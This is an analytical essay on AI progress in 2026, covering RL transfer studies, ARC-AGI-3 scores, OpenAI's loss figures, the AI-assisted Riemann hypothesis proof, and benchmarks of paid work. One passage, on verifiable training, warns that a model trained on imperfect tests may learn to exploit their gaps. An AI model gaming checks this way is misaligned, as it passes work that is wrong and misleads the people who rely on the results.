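The heavy programming practice of Sutskever's first student would be less worrying if it also improved other skills. Huan and colleagues looked for such transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared over 20 openly available models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other areas. When they trained one model on mathematics with RL, its gains carried over to other subjects fairly well, but training the same model to imitate worked solutions instead often damaged its other abilities. Poor transfer in released models may therefore come partly from how developers trained them.

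The benefits of RL also depend on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues trained models by RL on six kinds of problem. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables mostly when trained on those directly. They connect the difference to pretraining, which covers mathematics, programming and science much more thoroughly. This supports Pachocki's view that RL mainly draws out what a model has already learned in pretraining.

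Yue and colleagues tested that view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given many. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If RL raised its success rate to 60%, users would see a large improvement, even though the original model could already find the answer.

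By contrast, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that much longer RL on more varied tasks let a small model solve some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. So RL can probably add new skills as well as bring out existing ones. But all four studies used models that are small by frontier standards, so they can't show how far skills carry over when a company trains a frontier model on a much wider range of tasks.

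### What a perfect score means

By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The model may have a general ability to learn new games, or OpenAI may have trained it on so many similar games that little in the private ones was new to it.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether by accident or design. A model can invent new grid puzzles, solve them and have a program check the answers, and developers can then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few new ones would be very different from all those it had trained on. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had clearly seen ARC material, but it could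 have learned the colours from puzzles that had been public for years, and knowing them isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

The scores themselves are more informative, since some models do well on ARC-AGI-2 and very badly on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model, with date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
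| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 94.2% | 99.1% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but one scores 28 times as much as the other on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn new rules, one would expect their game scores to be closer. The comparison is rough because the squared scoring exaggerates differences. The ARC-AGI-3 results may also come from either harness, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

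Sceptics can also point out that frontier models started close to zero on each new version and caught up only once developers knew what the test looked like. This is suggestive, but the foundation chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a low starting score partly reflects that choice.

Some evidence favours a general ability. The foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them, so practising close copies of the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles. GPT-5.6's scores also tripled when OpenAI changed only what the model could remember, so the model already had much of the ability but couldn't show it in the standard harness. Google and Anthropic passed 97% within about ten weeks of Astra's release, but this is weak evidence either way, since they could have found the same general ability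 or bought the same kind of training data.

Both explanations may be partly right. Optimists about RL expect practice on thousands of varied games to produce a general skill at figuring games out, but it is unclear how well that skill would apply to problems unlike the practice games. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. A session also lasts only minutes, so it can't show whether a model could learn a trade over several months.

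Researchers could measure that reach by testing models on games increasingly different from anything they had practised. The foundation already has a crude measure of similarity, which treats two games as too similar if a single program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate programs would be. Scores that fell steadily as games became less similar to the training ones would suggest heavy practice, while scores that stayed high would suggest a general ability. Outsiders don't know which games the companies train on, so only the companies could do this properly. They could also train the same model with and without games and compare the results.

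The most practical test for outsiders is how models score on a new benchmark the day it is released, before developers can prepare for it. The test is fair only if the benchmark's designers choose the tasks without first checking which ones current models fail.

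## The record of frontier models: training loss, capability scores and new mathematics

Developers can prepare for almost any benchmark once they know what it looks like. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants the industry to track training loss, which should mean much the same in 2026 as it did in 2023. In November 2026 he published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, which gave outsiders a rare chance to see whether pretraining at a leading company was still improving.

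### OpenAI's loss series

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured how well its models predict a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. It tested base models, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. The table gives the main values OpenAI reported and the abilities Pachocki connects with them. The third column converts each loss L into e^−L, the typical probability the model gave the true next token.

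| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

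Chinchilla's predicted loss was 1.94, but that was on ordinary text, which is less repetitive than code, so comparing the two means little.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reportedly estimated on 24 November that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. These rates roughly fit OpenAI's figures, since three years at the slower rate would take GPT-4's loss from 0.91 to about 0.84, and half a year at the faster rate would then take it to 0.76. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in under five months at the faster rate or in nearly three years at the slower one. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.70 but doesn't know which, so almost any new ability would fit his forecast.

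The slow period suggests that loss doesn't explain every gain in capability. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

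That is strong evidence that RL and reasoning time matter a great deal. It doesn't show whether they created new abilities or drew out ones that GPT-4's base model already had. Pachocki would probably say they drew out existing ones. OpenAI could find out by applying its 2025 training methods to the GPT-4 base model. If the result came close to GPT-5.2, most of the ability must have been in the base model since 2023.

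The slow period may also reflect OpenAI's release choices more than the limits of pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a similar loss to GPT-5.5, which came out a year later. So OpenAI could already train a better predictor than the one behind GPT-5.2, but large models are expensive to run.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. It gives AI less of the credit, but says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites the chart as support for his view that pretraining had kept improving while RL got most of the attention. He would like to see the chart plotted against training compute instead of dates. OpenAI also published no parameter or token counts. The fall supports the expectation that pretraining will keep improving,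 but it can't show whether OpenAI stayed on an old scaling curve by using more compute or moved to a better one.

### Whether the shape of the curve is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's worry, doubts this but says it's possible, especially since OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

One possible cause is a change in how the models split text into tokens. OpenAI moved to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.91, so its total loss is 910. If the new tokeniser splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model would still have a total loss of 910, but its average would rise to 1.01. The change could therefore have made progress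 after GPT-4 look slower than it was. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

The choice of test text could affect the recent fall in loss. OpenAI chose code because its researchers rely on those numbers most. If it put more code into its training data in 2026, its models would predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training made their performance on code a poor guide to their general abilities. Publishing the same curve for novels, legal judgments and scientific papers would show how general the improvement was.

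Pachocki lists other limits of loss as a measure of progress. Companies train on different data and test on different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Loss also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown. He still thinks loss could help standardise how companies talk about progress, because lowering it has kept making models more intelligent.

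### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures progress from the other end, by combining the scores that models get on many benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index uses a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. With a = 1, the expected score rises to 73% for a model one unit better and 88% for a model two units better. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark is informative about both.

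The units of Epoch's capability scale are arbitrary, much like IQ points, so a rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

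The index and the loss changed pace at different times. The index sped up in 2024, when the loss of OpenAI's released models was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began falling about seven times faster, but the index for released models kept rising at about the same rate. One possible reason is that a company may need months of RL to make use of a better base model. Another is that the best models aren't public. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's study of Anthropic found that progress on the index was almost twice as fast as before once internal models were included.

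Epoch AI links the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning (RL) and more computing time per answer, which all arrived within a few months of each other. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because recent RL training hasn't focused on this kind of setting. If so, some of the gains from RL depend on tasks resembling the ones developers train for.

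People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others they have never practised, which is the main reason to believe in a general ability. Models' benchmark scores also rise together, but this can happen because a company worked on programming, mathematics and science separately and released all the improvements in one model. The index would rise in the same way if the company had made the model more intelligent in general, so it is better suited to tracking AGI in the performance sense than in the learning sense.

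### Open problems

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem nobody has solved, so open mathematical problems avoid the main doubt about perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Mathematicians also chose most of these problems long before anyone knew what would be hard for language models. However, a model's training data may still describe every technique a solution needs.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the recent run of results to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of them. The model took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s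 mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model, as The Next Web reported. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself.

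These results differ greatly in how much checking they have had:

| Result | State of checking |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Has a computer-checkable version; appears correct, but mathematicians trust it less than the Riemann proof |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Many have computer-checkable proofs; OpenAI says the others could contain errors |
| Stronger Navier–Stokes result | No outside check when announced |
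| Riemann hypothesis | Several independent checkers accept the proof; nobody fully understands it yet |

Doubts about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result concern its originality as well as its correctness. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports that some mathematicians were sceptical partly because of claims that OpenAI had relied on earlier researchers' work more than it acknowledged. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been making progress on the problem through a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. If a model mostly finished a nearly complete human argument, its proof would be weaker evidence that it can go beyond what people already know.

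A long list of successes is also weak evidence of how often models fail. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude failed but improved a related result. Companies have less reason to announce failures that produce nothing useful. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős run is designed to be more informative. It gives models a fixed budget to work on a set of 68 open problems and counts failures as well as successes.

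### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians use a formula to estimate how many primes there are below a given number, and the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of these errors depends on where a function now called the zeta function equals zero. He proposed that, apart from some easily described exceptions, all the zeros lie on a single line. If he was right, the errors are about as small as they could be. Below a trillion, for example, the best-known estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million out of nearly 38 billion primes.

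Alpöge says he found his proof by working with Claude. He released it only as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, without an ordinary paper. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses that the kernel follows fixed rules, unlike a language model, and rejects any argument with a gap, however persuasive.

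A proof in Lean can still mislead people if the kernel has a bug, the author has slipped in an unproven assumption, or the code proves something that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes checks for all three problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files passed Lean's kernel and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Independent checkers, including one written in a different programming language, also accepted the proof. Two tools confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

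On 21 November, the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. They checked an exported copy in case the original files contained malicious code. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) finds that experts still accept the proof. One physics student has publicly claimed that it is flawed.

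The proof is therefore almost certainly correct. Formal recognition will take longer, because the Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, the institute hadn't decided how its rules apply to a proof that relied so heavily on AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

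### Whether the proof contains new ideas

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it should require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. If Claude produced either, it would be hard to argue that language models can only rearrange their training data.

The best evidence so far is Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One such proof, by Stepanov, depends on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting a fivefold zero five times. Finding such a polynomial with a fivefold zero at every point of a set therefore proves that the set has at most 20 points.

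Repeated zeros are easy to recognise in polynomials, because the derivative is zero there too. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to apply this test to them. Alpöge says he had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and steered Claude towards the right analogy. This led them to try imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", a known operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested a chain whose length is the square root of how many numbers the sum covers. For a sum over the numbers up to a million, the chain would have about 1,000 links, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

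If this account is right, Claude made a creative leap built from known parts, like a lot of excellent human mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof mostly combined familiar ideas, while Claude's seemed at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said mathematicians know it is correct but don't yet know what it is.

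They may find out fairly soon. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Most of the original length evidently had little to do with the argument's difficulty.

The result also surprised nearly everyone. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. People who judged current methods by their past failures badly underestimated what those methods would do next. However, the proof is weak evidence of how much experience a system needs to learn a skill, since a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still need thousands of examples to learn a new tax form. Claude had probably read more mathematics than any person could, and according to the BBC report that Globes cites, companies spend tens of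 millions of dollars on computing power for problems like this.

### Why proofs may be a special case

A checker like Lean lets an unreliable model find correct proofs through repeated attempts. If a model finds a correct proof once in every 1,000 attempts, and Lean rejects the wrong ones, 5,000 attempts give it a 99.3% chance of producing a correct proof. If the same model were equally unreliable at business strategy, a company that asked it for 5,000 strategies would get about five good ones and have no quick way to tell which they were.

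Checking also stops errors from piling up. A writer who made one fatal mistake per million lines would have about a one in 24 million chance of completing 17 million lines without any. Lean identifies the faulty step, so a model can repair it and continue. Once Lean has accepted an intermediate result, the model can safely build on it. People who run companies or treat patients rarely get that kind of certainty about their earlier work.

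The same checks are useful for training, because RL needs tasks with reliable scores and Lean can score as many proofs as a company can afford to generate. Mathematics also rarely requires new information from outside, since theorems follow from the axioms. Reasoning alone can't show whether a new drug damages the liver.

Real work also tends to be less clearly defined. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that it can be unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. *Understanding AI* suggests we could end up with models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

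The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the more worrying conclusion that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. That would cover a lot of valuable work, since programmers can test their code and engineers can simulate a bridge before they build it. But these checks are weaker than Lean, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong in a case nobody thought of. A model trained on such tests may learn to exploit the gaps.

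Another, better argument that the skill could carry over is that a model needs something like taste to find a long proof, because Lean can reject a false step but can't identify which true statements are worth proving. Claude's suggestion for the length of the chain looks like taste, which a system might also use in science or engineering. But Alpöge chose the direction in which Claude made its discoveries. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* It is hard to tell how far Claude would have got without Alpöge to decide which early ideas were promising.

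Writing is a useful comparison because no program can reliably check whether prose is good. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds it very hard to get frontier models to write detective fiction. She says they write better when she gives them part of an obscure novel and asks what comes next than when she just asks them to write. This is one person's experience, and others praise the newest models' prose. But if she is right, pretraining has taught the models to write better than they usually do, and later training has failed to bring that ability out.

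## Tests on paid work and what practically close would mean

Few jobs have a checker like Lean, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how much paid work current methods can take over. Several groups have built more direct tests, in which models attempt work that clients and employers pay for. How much the scores matter depends partly on whether an AI company needs a system that learns like a person.

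### Why slow learning may still pay

Dwarkesh Patel argues that scaling can't close the data-efficiency gap, but he also thinks AI companies may do very well without closing it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he notes that the common tasks of an analyst or accountant come up often, so a company can collect examples of them and train a model until they are in distribution. It would be impractical to train a person who had to read every public code repository before she could program, because she would be old before she finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading in a data centre and then work on any number of projects at once.

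Suppose a company wants a model to assess a common kind of insurance claim. It pays 300 experts $20,000 each for worked examples and grading rules and spends $14 million on computing power, for a total of $20 million. The trained model then costs $2 per claim to run, while a person takes an hour and costs $40 per claim.

| Claims assessed | Training cost per claim | Total cost per claim | Person |
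|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $2,002 | $40 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $202 | $40 |
| 1 million | $20 | $22 | $40 |
| 10 million | $2 | $4 | $40 |

The model becomes cheaper than the person after about 526,000 claims. If a more data-efficient method cut the training cost to $2 million, it would become cheaper after about 53,000. So data efficiency determines how common a task has to be before a company will train a model for it, but it hardly matters for tasks far more common than that.

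Uncommon tasks, such as one firm's unusual procedures, may never reach the threshold. Patel thinks jobs differ in how much of their work companies can't prepare for, and that software engineers regularly face unfamiliar problems. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, largely because AI complements their work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, which fits his expectation but is far from confirming it.

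### What checking and leftover work cost

The insurance example leaves out mistakes. OpenAI's researchers included them when they introduced GDPval, a test made of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimate that a professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of the public tasks, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, which works out at about 76 cents. But a professional needed 109 minutes, or $86, to review its work, and GPT-5 had a win rate of only 39%. If a person reviews every result and does the task herself whenever the model fails, the average cost is:

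$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

The model is now only 1.18 times cheaper than the unaided professional. Having it retry until a result passes raises this to 1.63 times. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, made the work more expensive. A model that never failed would still cost about $87 a task if someone reviewed all its work, so it could cut costs by a factor of four at most.

Patwardhan and colleagues think the calculation somewhat underrates the models, because people would get better at prompting and reviewing, and human work needs review too. But they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

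The part of a job that AI can't do also limits how much AI can raise output. If a job takes 100 hours and AI takes over 90 of them, an employee can do the remaining work for ten such jobs in 100 hours. If AI takes over a share f of the job, output per person rises at most by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is twofold at 50%, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds far more than going from nothing to 90%, but the last few per cent probably include the situations nobody trained the model for.

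This formula assumes that the automated part takes none of the employee's time. In OpenAI's study, reviewing the model's work took 27% as long as doing the work. At that rate, an employee who has to review all the automated work becomes only 2.9 times as productive when 90% of her job is automated, and 3.6 times when 99% is. A company that wants a tenfold gain needs a model whose work it can leave unchecked at least most of the time.

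Long tasks are harder to complete reliably. If mistakes are independent and any uncorrected mistake makes the task fail, a model that gets 99% of steps right and corrects none of its mistakes will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the model would need to get about 99.9% of steps right, or notice and fix 90% of its mistakes.

### Three grades of practically close

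These limits suggest dividing "practically close" into three grades, which differ in what people still have to do:

- **Help with tasks.** A person gives the model pieces of work, checks what comes back and redoes the failures. The time spent checking limits the gain, probably to a small multiple.
- **Whole tasks.** The company uses most of the model's results without anyone checking them one by one. People decide what needs doing and handle the rest of the job, so 1/(1 − f) sets the limit.
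- **Whole jobs.** The system also deals with whatever nobody foresaw, such as a client who changes her mind or a new tax form. No leftover human work holds output back.

The economic difference between AI that can do whole tasks and AI that can do whole jobs could be enormous. If AI can do only whole tasks, human labour remains the bottleneck and may even become more valuable. If it can do whole jobs, a company could add workers by buying more chips. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems", which seems to require AI that can do close to whole jobs for most work.

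A system that learns slowly could clearly reach the first two grades. It is less certain that it could do whole jobs, because a person in a new job gets better at it over months. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports Patel's argument that current AI can't replace most white-collar employees because it lacks continual learning, though Mowshowitz is less sceptical about the pace of progress. Whether a system could do whole jobs without continual learning depends on how good the substitutes are. The tests on paid work mostly concern the first two grades.

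### Four tests

GDPval is the broadest test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real projects that freelancers had already finished. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests long office tasks from three highly paid professions. METR's time horizon covers mainly software engineering. The later results for GDPval and APEX-Agents come from a comparison in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), and newer models may well have scored higher.

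| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 170 tasks |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 | 2 hours on average | 1 second to 30 hours |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation | Three human evaluators | A language model with a checklist | Automatic scoring |
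| Human baseline | A professional's version | The freelancer's finished work | None in the score | Time engineers took |
| Launch result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) |
| Later result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

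For **GDPval**, OpenAI chose occupations that have high total wages, are done mostly on computers and belong to the largest sectors of the American economy. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average. One task is to prepare a quote for a medical equipment customer, using a price list and international standards. Graders compared the model's version with a professional's without being told which was which, though they may sometimes have guessed because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it won or tied. Any two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so small differences in score mean little.

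Other experts then looked at the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but worse than the professional's. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, which is roughly one in every 50 of all deliverables. A firm that sent out 1,000 unchecked documents a week would have about 20 such failures, so a model could score near 50% on this test and still be useful only for helping with tasks.

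Artificial Analysis, which tests models, has since run newer ones on the public tasks. But according to Brand and Burnham, it ranks models against each other and leaves out the human work, so its results can't show how much of the remaining gap with professionals has closed. The results do show differences in how models work, with GPT-6 Astra taking 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 taking 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

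The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, most of which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought from freelancers on Upwork. The average project had cost $633, and the median $200. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's. They agreed 94% of the time, though agreement was easier because nearly every AI version failed. In early tests, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes, and almost 18% of deliverables contained corrupt or unusable files.

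Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Early coverage, including Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1% for Fable 5. Part of the rise since launch came from a better harness, in which a second copy of the model criticises the work as a demanding client would. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables that the Center showed in detail was good enough for a client to accept.

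Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. At that maximum, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by 0.158), more than the average freelancer charged. The true figure is lower because $150 was a cap. But a client would also have to find the good deliverables among the bad ones without the freelancers' finished work for comparison.

In APEX-Agents, the model has to find the relevant documents in a file system that also contains duplicates, unfinished work and material about other clients. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a model passes a task only if it meets every item on the checklist. If each task had ten items and a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only about 35% of tasks. *Is Bash All You Need?* also warns against comparing scores from different set-ups, because the public leaderboard uses maximum reasoning and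 a newer version of the tools.

A newer test, Agents' Last Exam, shows the same difference between mostly right and completely right. It consists of professional workflows on real software, and the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 of them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average score of 77.4%, but it passed only 45.9% of tasks. Mostly right work may still be very useful to someone who can finish the job herself, but the pass rate is the more relevant measure for a company that wants to hand over whole tasks.

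### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Stricter judging probably doesn't explain the gap, because both tests count work that matches the professional's. GDPval is arguably stricter, since acceptable work still loses if the professional's is better.

The most important difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and the results are usually documents or spreadsheets. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index leans heavily towards visual and audio work, because evaluators had to be able to view or hear the result in a web browser. One project required a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Models are much weaker at this kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues observed that models also have trouble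 noticing their own mistakes when checking means watching a video or walking through a building in 3D.

Freelance projects also have many parts, and one bad part can ruin the whole project. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A grader who saw only the picture might have passed the project.

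The difference in average length can't explain much by itself, although the projects took people four times as long. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index they did no worse on projects that took people longer.

The original set-up may also have held the models back. Brand and Burnham report that the models initially had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. After the testers allowed more time and added programs, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

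All this fits Patel's claim that models do well on the kinds of work companies have trained them for. AI companies have plenty of text and spreadsheets, but far fewer recordings of someone building a 3D model and correcting it. However, a general weakness at seeing and hearing would also produce this pattern. It would favour Patel's explanation if companies collected thousands of 3D projects to train on and scores then rose sharply on 3D work but barely moved on music.

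### Time horizons

METR hired engineers to work through tasks of very different lengths and recorded how long they took. For each model, it fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the time humans took, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the method's great advantage is putting very weak and very strong models on one scale. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds.

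A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for work of that length. A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. If h is 12 hours, the model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of about seven minutes. Real curves can be steeper or flatter, and METR can't measure 99% reliability well with 170 tasks. But the example shows why a model with a long 50% horizon may still be suitable only for helping people with tasks.

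METR also publishes horizons at an 80% success rate. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that these have grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizons but are much shorter. The 80% horizon is more useful for someone deciding whether to hand over whole tasks, though even an 80% success rate would be too low for many jobs.

The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This holds reasonably well for programming but not for the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that models failed at some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. We therefore can't treat a time horizon for software as a time horizon for work in general.

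### What the tests leave out

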